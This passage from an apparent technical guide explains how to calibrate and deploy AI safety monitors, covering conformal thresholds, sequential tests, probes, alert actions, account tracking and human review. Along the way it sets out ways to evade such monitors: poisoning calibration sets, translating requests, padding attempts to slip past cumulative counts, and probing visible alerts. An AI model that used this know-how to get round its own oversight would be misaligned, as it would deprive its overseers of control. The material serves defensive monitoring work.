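The simpler of their two methods is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for machine learning in general. Take *n* acceptable responses and count how many, *k*, have a maximum score above a candidate threshold. The threshold is allowed if:

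(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 1,999 acceptable responses and a budget of 1%, *k* + 1 can be at most 20, so the operator can allow 19 false alarms in the calibration set. The threshold is the 20th-highest of the 1,999 maximum scores, and the monitor flags any response that scores above it.

The added 1 stands for the next response. If it comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 2,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 20, and the chance of that is 20 in 2,000, or 1%. This holds regardless of the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector, so even a useless detector would stay within the budget, though it would catch almost nothing.

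The proof has two conditions. The cases must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The error must also never increase as the threshold moves in the direction meant to reduce it. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold never adds any. The share of alerts that are wrong can rise or fall as the threshold goes up, so the method cannot limit that share directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the second condition the error can exceed the budget by almost any amount.

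Schirmer and colleagues also use the method to limit misses. In this case, the operator calibrates on harmful responses and picks the highest threshold that still catches enough of them. This does not limit false alarms, and in their mathematics test the false alarm rate was high when they allowed few misses.

### Ask for a guarantee about this calibration set

Conformal risk control holds the false positive rate to 1% only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 1,999 responses and 19 allowed false alarms, the true rate will fall between about 0.6% and 1.5% for 95% of calibration sets, and it will exceed 1% for almost half of all sets.

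The stricter method chooses a threshold that keeps the true false positive rate within the budget with high confidence, such as 95%. For each candidate threshold, the operator computes an upper limit on this rate that would hold for 95% of calibration sets, then picks the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the budget. With the same 1,999 responses, an exact calculation allows 12 false alarms instead of 19. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would allow 10. The higher threshold gives more certainty about false alarms but lets more harmful responses through.

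If the calibration set is too small, no threshold qualifies. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest score in the set. Consider the score that exactly a share *α* of acceptable responses would exceed. The chance that all *n* calibration responses fall at or below it is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. If that happens, the highest calibration score may be too low a threshold, and the operator wants the chance of this to be at most *δ*, which is 5% for 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives:

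*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

| False alarm budget | Fewest safe cases, average guarantee | Fewest safe cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These numbers are the minimum needed to set any threshold. With so few cases, one odd but acceptable response with a very high score sets the threshold alone, and the monitor may catch little. The cases must also be independent. Sixty checks on one conversation count as one case, and sixty rewordings of one request count as only slightly more than one.

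A few labelling errors can also push the threshold up. Harmful responses mislabelled as safe will tend to have the highest scores in the calibration set, so ten of them among the 1,999 could use up more than half of the 19 allowed false alarms.

### When scores come in steps

Language models asked to state a probability tend to answer in round numbers, which limits the thresholds an operator can choose. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models separate phishing and spam from legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores to nearly 40,000 emails and GPT-4o gave 10. BERT, a small classifier trained for the task, gave 1,176.

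One study compared an ordinary threshold, chosen on validation data, with a conformal threshold based on 2,000 legitimate emails, both with a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Emails caught, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Emails caught, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
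| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Bista and colleagues also tried two standard methods for turning scores into more accurate probabilities. These changed nothing for Claude and GPT-4o, because they relabel the scores but keep them in the same order, and emails that shared a score still share one afterwards. The operator therefore has the same few thresholds to choose from. For GPT-4o, the nearest threshold that met the 1% budget was so strict that it missed almost half of the unwanted emails.

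Finer scores help more than a better way of choosing a threshold among coarse ones. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, a single run caught 28.5% of unwanted emails and the average of three runs caught 73.2%, both with a false positive rate of about 0.5%. Averaging requires three model calls per email. An operator who uses a reasoning model as a guard should count how many distinct scores it produces before promising a low false positive rate.

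In the same experiment, the researchers varied the size of the calibration set. With BERT and a 1% budget, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

### Plain thresholds and sequential tests

A plain threshold reacts to the single highest score and ignores the rest. A sequential test accumulates evidence over the whole response. After each check, it computes a ratio:

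*M* = probability of the scores so far if the response is bad / probability of the same scores if it is good

Suppose a detector's verdict is either "high" or "low". It is high on 60% of checks for harmful responses and 20% of checks for acceptable ones, and the verdicts are independent. Every high verdict multiplies the ratio by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and every low verdict multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The test raises an alert when the ratio reaches 1/*α*, which is 100 for a 1% budget. If the ratio starts at 1, four high verdicts in a row bring it to 81, and a fifth brings it to 243 and raises the alert.

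The threshold of 1/*α* comes from Ville's inequality. The ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against an acceptable response at fair odds. The gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching £100, however long the game lasts. The threshold therefore needs no correction for the number of checks. Sadhuka and colleagues also rely on a proof that no other test of this kind gathers evidence against bad responses faster on average, when evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale.

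The proof assumes the operator knows both probabilities exactly. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a separate small classifier for each step, and the estimates can be wrong enough to push the false alarm rate over budget. Their main method, e-valuator, therefore records the highest ratio in each good calibration sequence and uses those values, rather than 1/*α*, to set a high-confidence threshold.

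Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator performed much better than plain thresholds. On questions that require several searches, with a false alarm limit of 40%, e-valuator caught 78% of failing agent runs with 31% false alarms. A plain threshold calibrated with the same confidence caught 36% with 12% false alarms. On mathematics problems, with a limit of 30%, e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8.

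Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They used two plain thresholds, one from conformal risk control and one from the high-confidence method, and two sequential tests, one with the 1/*α* threshold and one with a calibrated threshold. In mathematics, they tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of the solutions. For harmful content, they used the Streaming Content Monitor's scores on FineHarm and Llama Guard's scores on a collection of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model.

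Both plain thresholds stayed within their false-alarm budgets on every test. The sequential test with the 1/*α* threshold exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model, as expected if its estimated ratios were inaccurate. It also caught the most wrong solutions at small budgets, but part of that advantage came from the extra false alarms. The calibrated sequential test and the high-confidence plain threshold caught similar numbers of wrong solutions. The calibrated sequential test caught the most harmful content in the conversations, while the plain thresholds caught the most in FineHarm.

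The plain thresholds raised their correct alerts earlier in every test. These results probably differ from those of Sadhuka and colleagues partly because the two teams measure delay differently. Sadhuka and colleagues count steps, while Schirmer and colleagues leave missed cases out of their detection delay, so a sequential test that catches extra cases near the end will look slower even if it is just as fast on the rest.

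The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With Llama Guard's scores, no method caught more than 80% of the harmful conversations, whereas detection on FineHarm was nearly perfect with the Streaming Content Monitor's scores. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics scorer with the Mistral model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, detection at a budget of about 30% fell from more than 90% to around 50%. A plain threshold is the sensible starting point for most operators, since it needs no extra classifiers. But the experiments only tested budgets from 5% to 50%, so neither paper shows which rule is better at a budget of 0.1%.

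### Four probes that ranked well and alerted badly

Gao tested what happens when someone takes a probe with a high AUROC and sets a calibrated threshold on it. The study covers four tasks:

- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor has to recognise requests where the stakes are high.
- In a dataset from LASR, it has to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request before the model has written anything.
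- In AgentDojo, it reads a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent just after the agent has received a planted instruction, and predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts before each action whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

For each task, Gao compared a monitor based on visible text, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. The thresholds had to keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Before looking at the results, Gao also required each monitor to catch at least 80% of cases at both limits.

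| Task and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, probe on last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
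| AgentDojo, probe on average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe on last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

All the monitors fell short of 80%, but for different reasons. The calibration set for high-stakes requests had only 69 negative cases, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them. A threshold set that way produces false alarms in about 1.4% of cases on average, far below the 5% the operator was willing to accept, and it misses high-stakes requests that a lower threshold would catch. Some high-stakes requests also scored no higher than ordinary ones.

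The refusal data had 372 negative cases, so sample size was a smaller problem, but the two groups' scores overlapped too much at the high end. A looser 5% threshold without the confidence requirement raised the probe's detection only from 71.9% to 74.8%. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data. On the 762 requests that had not, the combined monitor caught 70.7% at the 5% budget and 77.4% at the 10% budget.

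Gao then trained a monitor on the refusal data, focusing the training on how well it ranked responses at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that budget. The result is tentative because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% budget cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

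On AgentDojo, thresholds set on the calibration data did not perform as expected on the test data. The 10% threshold for the last-token probe was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so it should have flagged about 5% of new cases. That is roughly four of the 75 test cases, but it flagged 14. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same source. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the guarantee does not cover a change of tasks.

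At a 5% budget, the probe that averaged all tokens caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection. Its AUROC of 0.922 measures how well it ranks individual attempts, but the threshold applies to cases, each made up of ten attempts at the same task. A probe can rank most attempts correctly and still fail if a few safe attempts have the highest scores, because those attempts set the threshold. Gao planned for at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed, and labels the result as having too little support. The true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

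At the 5% budget, the text monitor also caught a larger share of cases when each had one attempt (35.7%) than when each had ten (5.3%). The one-attempt test had only 14 cases to catch, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But an operator whose agents run each task once should not use a threshold or detection rate from a test with ten attempts per task.

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao's procedure failed at an earlier stage. The test runs produced 2,237 moments at which the monitor could read the agent, but the calibration set came from only 23 independent task templates without a failure. The procedure needs 29 such templates for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget, so it set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alert. Reporting the monitor's false positive rate as 0% would be accurate but badly misleading, because it also caught no failures.

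Adding activations to the text monitor did help in the first two tasks. At the 5% budget, it raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. Gao objects to treating a good ranking as proof of a usable alarm. The budgets in all four tasks were also at least 50 times the 0.1% that a live chatbot might need.

### Separate thresholds for topics and groups

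A monitor can stay within its overall false alarm budget while one group of users gets most of the false alarms. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor raised two false alarms at the 5% budget, both on tasks in the messaging service Slack. Its false positive rate was 2.7% overall and 14.3% for Slack. These counts are tiny, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their clusters of safe examples.

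One remedy, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, is to calibrate a threshold for each group and use the highest for all of them. If cookery needs a threshold of 0.70, chemistry 0.80 and medicine 0.95, using 0.95 throughout keeps every topic within the budget, but the monitor then misses harmful chemistry responses that score between 0.80 and 0.95.

Separate thresholds avoid that loss. They also let the operator take into account how much harm a missed response could do, for example by accepting more false alarms on chemical weapons than on rude language. But each group needs its own calibration set. For 20 topics and a false-alarm budget of 0.1%, the minimum is 20 × 2,995, or about 60,000 safe cases. With 95% confidence for each topic separately, one topic in 20 can be expected to exceed its budget. The operator needs roughly 6,000 cases per topic, or 120,000 in total, for 95% confidence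 that all 20 are within budget.

Separate thresholds also let attackers choose which one applies to them. Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili, so a separate Swahili threshold would have to be very high to stay within the budget. An attacker could then translate a harmful request into Swahili and face a much weaker check. Separate thresholds are safer for groups that people cannot easily join, such as customers with a verified identity, than for languages, topics or stated occupations.

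### When attackers choose the inputs

A false alarm budget can still hold under new attacks on the monitor, because it concerns only acceptable responses. A better jailbreak lowers the detection rate but does not change the false positive rate. Bista and colleagues make this distinction and name two kinds of attack that could push false alarms over the budget.

An attacker could tamper with a calibration set drawn from live traffic by sending many harmless requests designed to get high scores. In the example with 1,999 responses and 19 allowed false alarms, 20 high-scoring responses would be enough to fill the places above the threshold and push it up. An attacker can also change ordinary users' traffic, for instance by filling a popular web page with alarming words so that harmless summaries of it set off alerts.

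Ordinary changes in traffic also weaken the guarantee. If 2% of acceptable traffic is of a kind missing from the calibration set, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate can produce a rate of up to 3%. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, a threshold set for 1% produced 2.1% false positives. An operator therefore has to recalibrate as traffic changes.

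Guarantees about detection are much more fragile. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) apply the conformal method to attacks instead of safe cases. They collect conversations in which an attacker tries to jailbreak a model over several turns, and set the threshold so that the monitor stops a chosen share of them before the first harmful answer. With 416 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold may let at most 19 through.

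They argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it sounds. It applies only to whole conversations, so the attacker may adapt from turn to turn. If a company picks testers at random from a pool, and each tries as hard as possible, the guarantee covers the next tester from that pool. But real attackers do not come from that pool. They appear after the monitor is in place, learn from its refusals and share what works.

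Zhang and colleagues checked how much this matters by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on three others. The guarantee held with most of the detectors they tried but failed with some, including one built on Prompt Guard 2. The three new strategies were already public, and nobody had designed them to beat this monitor, so the test is weak evidence about attackers who target it. In their main comparison, which limited false refusals to 5%, the best versions of the monitor let through 3% to 13% of attacks written by a language model. They let through 20% to 47% of attacks based on prompts written by people, although the harmless conversations in those tests also came from a different source.

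A guarantee that 95% of attacks will fail also covers only a single attempt by a random attacker. Someone who can make 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, will succeed at least once 64% of the time. The chance of a false alarm grows over many checks in the same way.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two extensions for inputs that differ from the calibration set. If the operator knows how much more common each kind of input will become, it can weight the calibration cases to match, but it won't know this in advance for attacks. The operator can also calibrate against the worst case in a fixed list of changes. For each known attack, it would try every listed disguise, such as translation or Base64, and use the lowest score. The guarantee then covers attackers who pick the best disguise on the list, but not those who use an unlisted one. This method also lowers the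 threshold, which causes more false alarms.

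## Decide what an alert does

The right threshold depends on what happens when a score exceeds it. An operator can accept many false alarms if each one delays a user by half a second, but very few if each one closes an account. The table lists the possible actions roughly in order of how badly they affect a user who has done nothing wrong.

| Action | What a false alarm costs the user | Main weakness |
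|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Some privacy | The harmful text still gets out |
| Ask a stronger detector | A short pause | The stronger detector also makes mistakes |
| Rewrite or regenerate | A few seconds, perhaps a blander answer | An attacker gets another try |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A worse answer | The weaker model may still give some help |
| Refuse | The answer | The attacker can reword the request and try again |
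| Stop an agent | The rest of the task | Earlier actions stand |
| Send to a person | Hours of waiting, and a stranger reads the exchange | Reviewers are few |
| Restrict the account | Access for unrelated work | The attacker can open another account |

The order can change with the details. For example, if a person reviews the exchange after the system has refused, this adds no waiting time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system in which an alert triggers a stronger detector. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The text then resumes or stops permanently, so a false alarm at the first stage only causes a pause.

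Regenerating a flagged response weakens the monitor. Suppose a jailbroken model writes a harmful answer every time, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. If the system makes one attempt, a harmful answer gets through 10% of the time. If it makes up to three, one gets through about 27% of the time. An operator who regenerates should therefore change something between attempts, for example by removing the web page that contained planted instructions.

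Stopping an agent can leave a task half done, such as a flight booked without a hotel. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for agents that act outside the user's instructions, which is also what a prompt injection causes. The monitor runs while the agent works and can pause or end the conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to resume, but conversations stopped in the developer interface cannot resume. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. An operator can reduce that risk by holding only the actions that software cannot undo. At a score of 0.6, for example, the email assistant could keep opening messages but would have to wait before making a payment.

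### Cheap actions justify low thresholds

The threshold rule applies to each action separately. An action is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is now the loss from taking that action wrongly and *M* is the harm the action prevents. Suppose *M* is 10,000, measured in the same unit as *F*.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Act if the chance of harm exceeds |
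|---|---|---|
| Pause for a second check | 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Refuse | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Suspend the account | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the average exchange already exceeds the first threshold, so the operator should run the second check on every exchange unless the compute costs too much. Suspension requires far stronger evidence, which a single alert rarely provides when most alerts are false.

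The table assumes that each action prevents all the harm. If falling back to a weaker model prevents only half of it, *M* is 5,000 and the threshold for that action roughly doubles. Logging prevents no harm by itself, so its value depends on whether anyone uses the logs.

### Two thresholds and three bands

A monitor with two thresholds, like Kramár and colleagues' cascade for Gemini, can take a different action in each band of scores. The invented example below covers 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

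| Score | Exchanges | Harmful ones | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 9,450,000 | 20 | Release the text |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 549,000 | 380 | Hold the text and ask a stronger detector; refuse if it confirms |
| Above 0.95 | 1,000 | 600 | Refuse at once |

Suppose the stronger detector confirms 4,000 cases in the middle band, including 342 of the 380 harmful ones. The system then refuses 5,000 exchanges a day, a flag rate of 0.05%. Of those refusals, 942 are correct, so the system catches 94% of the harmful exchanges.

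Neither threshold would work as well alone. Refusing everything above 0.95 would catch only 60% of the harmful exchanges, while refusing everything above 0.30 would catch 98% but deny about 549,000 people a day an acceptable answer.

The upper band contains 400 false alarms, and the stronger detector could clear nearly all of them with only 1,000 extra checks. But if it also missed 10% of the harmful exchanges there, the system would release 60 more of them. An operator should refuse at once if they consider a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, but check first if they consider it only three times as bad.

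### OpenAI's two-stage monitor for biology

OpenAI has used special biology safeguards since at least July 2025, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat that agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a monitor with two stages that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It works as follows:

1. A fast topic classifier scans the messages in every conversation and determines whether they concern one of these subjects. OpenAI runs several such classifiers, some on activations, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the next stage.
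2. A reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which category of a threat taxonomy the response belongs to, if any. It blocks responses in the high-risk categories.
3. Alerts also count towards the account's record. An account that reaches a set risk level may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a review by a person.

The topic classifier only has to identify the subject of a response, because the reasoning model then judges whether the response is dangerous. For example, the classifier can flag both a question about growing cells for a school project and one about growing a pathogen, and the reasoning model can tell them apart. Identifying the subject is easier than judging danger, but an attacker who disguises the subject could still get past the classifier.

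In biology, the monitor blocks some legitimate research, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing a toxin or scaling up a restricted process. Vetted organisations can apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which allows some of this work. Their traffic is still monitored, and the most dangerous help stays blocked.

OpenAI tests the monitor on borderline cases from live traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour that has not appeared in traffic. Experts check the examples. The company reports that the reasoning model performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. It also publishes results for the model's own refusals and for a test that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran on the model with its safeguards.

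| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely, model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely, model alone | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused, model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Requests meant for refusal refused, with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed, with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

The last two rows use SecureBio's requests and its view of what a model should refuse, so their lower figures do not mean the safeguards made the model less safe. These figures also combine the model's own refusals with blocks, so 82.9% is not the monitor's detection rate. The gain came with more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 1% to 4.7% in SecureBio's test.

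Stronger evidence for the monitor comes from cases where the model's own refusals failed. In tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI found that experts could get past the model's biology training with sustained effort, but that the reasoning classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar case with a newer OpenAI model, released in November. In a test about evading screening, an early version rarely refused requests with the biology classifiers switched off, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even with the classifiers off.

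OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make the two layers less likely to fail on the same requests. But attackers can sometimes beat both. Britain's AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. A model's own resistance to jailbreaks can also weaken between releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's report that it had to adjust both models' refusals after their resistance declined.

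OpenAI worries less about a single response that gets past one layer, because it expects someone building a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, a monitor that catches most attempts can stop the project by identifying the account. The argument is weaker if one answer supplies the only step the attacker lacks, or if the attacker spreads the questions over many accounts.

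### Repeated alerts from one account

Counting alerts per account makes it much harder for an attacker to succeed by trying repeatedly. The attacker in the earlier example, whose attempts each have a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If the operator suspends the account at the third alert, the attacker fails whenever the monitor catches the first three attempts, so the chance of any success falls to 14%. Opening five accounts gives the attacker at least 15 attempts and raises that chance to 54%. Account limits therefore work best where new accounts are hard to get, for example because they require a verified identity.

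False alarms also cluster among particular users. Suppose ordinary users each send 200 messages a month, and 0.04% of those messages trigger a false alarm. About 8 in 100,000 of these users will get three or more false alarms in a month. A virologist who sends as many messages, but whose work triggers a false alarm on 2% of them, has a 76% chance of getting three or more. A simple count of alerts would therefore flag the virologist almost as reliably as it flags an attacker.

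A graduated response reduces the damage. OpenAI lists several steps short of a ban: extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access, and loss of the most advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can also switch GPT-6 Astra to a setting in which the model itself refuses more dual-use requests. Ideally, OpenAI would invite the virologist to apply for trusted access and restrict the attacker.

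The operator must also decide whether to count alerts by account or by end user. A company that builds a chatbot on a rented model may send the messages of 10,000 customers through one account, and one abusive customer could then get the whole chatbot restricted. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against the abusive user alone.

### A jump in alerts across the service

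A rise in alerts from many accounts at once may mean that someone has published a new jailbreak. It may also follow a faulty update to the monitor or a news story that leads thousands of people to ask about a virus. Small rises are hard to spot because the daily count varies anyway.

The cumulative-sum rule, often called CUSUM, adds up small excesses over several days. With *x*ₜ for the number of alerts on day *t*:

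*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The operator investigates when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. The reference value *k* is usually halfway between the normal level and the level the operator wants to detect. Days below *k* reduce *S*, but never below zero, so a quiet month does not hide a later rise.

Suppose the service normally has 5,000 alerts a day with a standard deviation of 200, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5,400. Then *k* is 5,200, and the operator chooses 600 for *h*.

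| Day | Alerts | Alerts minus 5,200 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,900 | −300 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,450 | 250 | 250 |
| 4 | 5,350 | 150 | 400 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 300 | 700 |

The sum passes 600 on day 5. A rule that alerts only when a single day exceeds 5,600, three standard deviations above the average, would have missed the rise so far. If the daily numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, the cumulative sum takes just under four days on average to detect a lasting rise to 5,400 and raises a false alarm about once in 2,000 days. The single-day rule takes more than six days on average and raises a false alarm about once in 740 days.

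Traffic differs on weekends and grows over time, so the operator should apply the rule to the flag rate and compare each day with the same day of earlier weeks. A second sum that tracks unusually low values can reveal a detector that has stopped working. Neither sum will detect a jailbreak that the monitor misses completely, because such a jailbreak produces no alerts.

The same rule works for one account if each alert adds 1 and each message subtracts 0.01. Three alerts within 20 messages bring the sum to at least 2.8, which exceeds a limit of 2.5, but alerts spaced 100 messages apart never reach the limit because the sum returns to zero between them. An attacker who knows this can pad each attempt with 100 harmless messages, although this takes time and money.

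### How many reviewers the alerts need

If a monitor flags 0.05% of ten million exchanges a day, it produces 5,000 daily alerts. If a reviewer can handle 200 a day, the operator needs 25 reviewers on duty. Each reviewer would have 2.4 minutes per alert in an eight-hour day with no breaks. If reviewers work five days a week, covering all seven days takes 35 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

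If alerts rise by 10% and the team stays the same size, 500 cases a day go unread, and after ten days the backlog equals a full day's work. To manage the backlog, the operator can have reviewers read the most dangerous categories first, or group alerts by account so that a reviewer opens one case instead of a dozen.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Under some simplifying assumptions, the agreement between the security experts in *CyberDualEval* implied that each was wrong about 10% of the time. In the two-threshold example, 942 of the 5,000 alerts were correct. Reviewers with that error rate would confirm about 848 of these and about 406 of the 4,058 false alarms. Almost a third of the confirmed cases would then be wrong, which is far too many for account suspensions. If a second person independently reviewed every confirmed case, only about 5% of the cases both confirmed would be wrong. The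 second review would require six or seven more reviewers a day, and the two reviews together would dismiss 19% of the real cases.

These calculations hold only if reviewers give the 200th case of the day as much attention as the first. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention among people who see many alerts, most of them false. In the example, more than four in five alerts are false, so a tired reviewer who dismisses everything is right most of the time, and the team's overall accuracy barely reflects the problem. The team can detect it by mixing known harmful cases into the queue. Ten a day for each of 25 reviewers would take up 5% of their time and provide 250 test cases, enough to estimate the team's daily detection rate to within about four percentage points. Comparing detection rates at the start and end of shifts would show whether 200 cases a day is too many.

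Better automated checks reduce the load on human reviewers. The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list four layers of checks on the company's internal traffic before human response: activation probes, a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

### Tell the user or stay silent

An operator cannot hide an outright refusal from the user, though it can hide the reason. It can also hide that an alert logged the exchange, sent it for review, switched the user to a weaker model or applied a stricter setting to the account.

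The main argument for telling users is that silent safeguards mislead people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weaker model's answer may rely on a worse analysis, or publish a comparison that credits the wrong model. A developer may spend days looking for a bug in their code when the cause is a false alarm. Users who later discover that the system switched models without telling them may also stop trusting answers that no safeguard changed.

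Visible alerts also help the operator find its own errors, because people appeal only when they know that a safeguard acted. In the two-threshold example, the monitor refuses about 4,058 acceptable exchanges a day. If 2% of those users appeal, the operator gets about 81 likely false alarms, which one reviewer can examine in less than half a day. Appeals are a biased sample, since attackers can appeal too and most honest users don't, but the operator can use them to find subjects where the monitor often fails.

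Alerts should arguably be silent because every visible one gives an attacker information. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from vague to explicit, and the monitor blocks all versions beyond some point. If each attempt shows whether the monitor acted, the attacker can find the most explicit version that passes in about ten tries by halving the range each time. If flagged requests instead get a plausible answer from a weaker model, the attacker has to judge each answer's quality, which is slow and needs expertise. But users can often detect the switch to a weaker model from an answer's style or speed, and a skilled attacker can notice this more easily than an ordinary user.

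When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it told four private testing organisations which stages of its safeguards had blocked their attempts. OpenAI says this feedback let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. Even with it, none of the four found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. The tests do not show how much time the feedback saved.

The two sides disagree more about how much detail to give users than about whether to tell them that a safeguard acted. A message can name the broad subject and explain how to appeal without revealing the score, the stage that raised the alert or the phrase that caused it. Honest users need little more than that, and the message withholds the details that would help attackers most. The operator can also delay notice of an account restriction so that an attacker cannot tell which attempt caused it, but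 the delay leaves honest users confused for longer. Anthropic moved from silent to visible safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Prompt injection strengthens the case for disclosure, because the user is usually the victim. Someone whose assistant tried to forward an invoice needs to know which message caused it and whether any earlier action succeeded. OpenAI lets business customers send alerts about misaligned agents directly to their security teams. OpenAI cannot always explain a decision in detail, because it has promised some customers not to keep their data. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, so letting them read the explanation and resume would defeat the purpose of the alert.

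## Test the monitor before release and keep it valid afterwards

Developers use their examples to train the detector and set the threshold, so good results on those examples are weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on new ones. The operator therefore needs fresh tests. The table lists five in the order an operator would run them. The quick ones come first because the later ones can take weeks.

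| Test | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases from unseen sources | Detection rate on unfamiliar material | Detection of attacks designed to beat this monitor |
| Ordinary traffic | False positive rate | Whether the monitor catches anything |
| Hard harmless cases | Whether the detector can tell danger from subject matter | How often such cases occur |
| Skilled people trying to defeat the monitor | How much work it takes to find a weakness | That no other weakness exists |
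| Shadow run on live traffic | Flag rate and workload in real conditions | How users and attackers react to alerts |

### Harmful cases from unseen sources

Developers often test a detector on randomly held-out prompts from the same collections used to train it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this overstates performance, using probes and 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.997 when tested this way, but only 0.912 when each collection was left out of training in turn and used as the test set. Across four models, leaving out whole collections lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with ordinary cross-validation.

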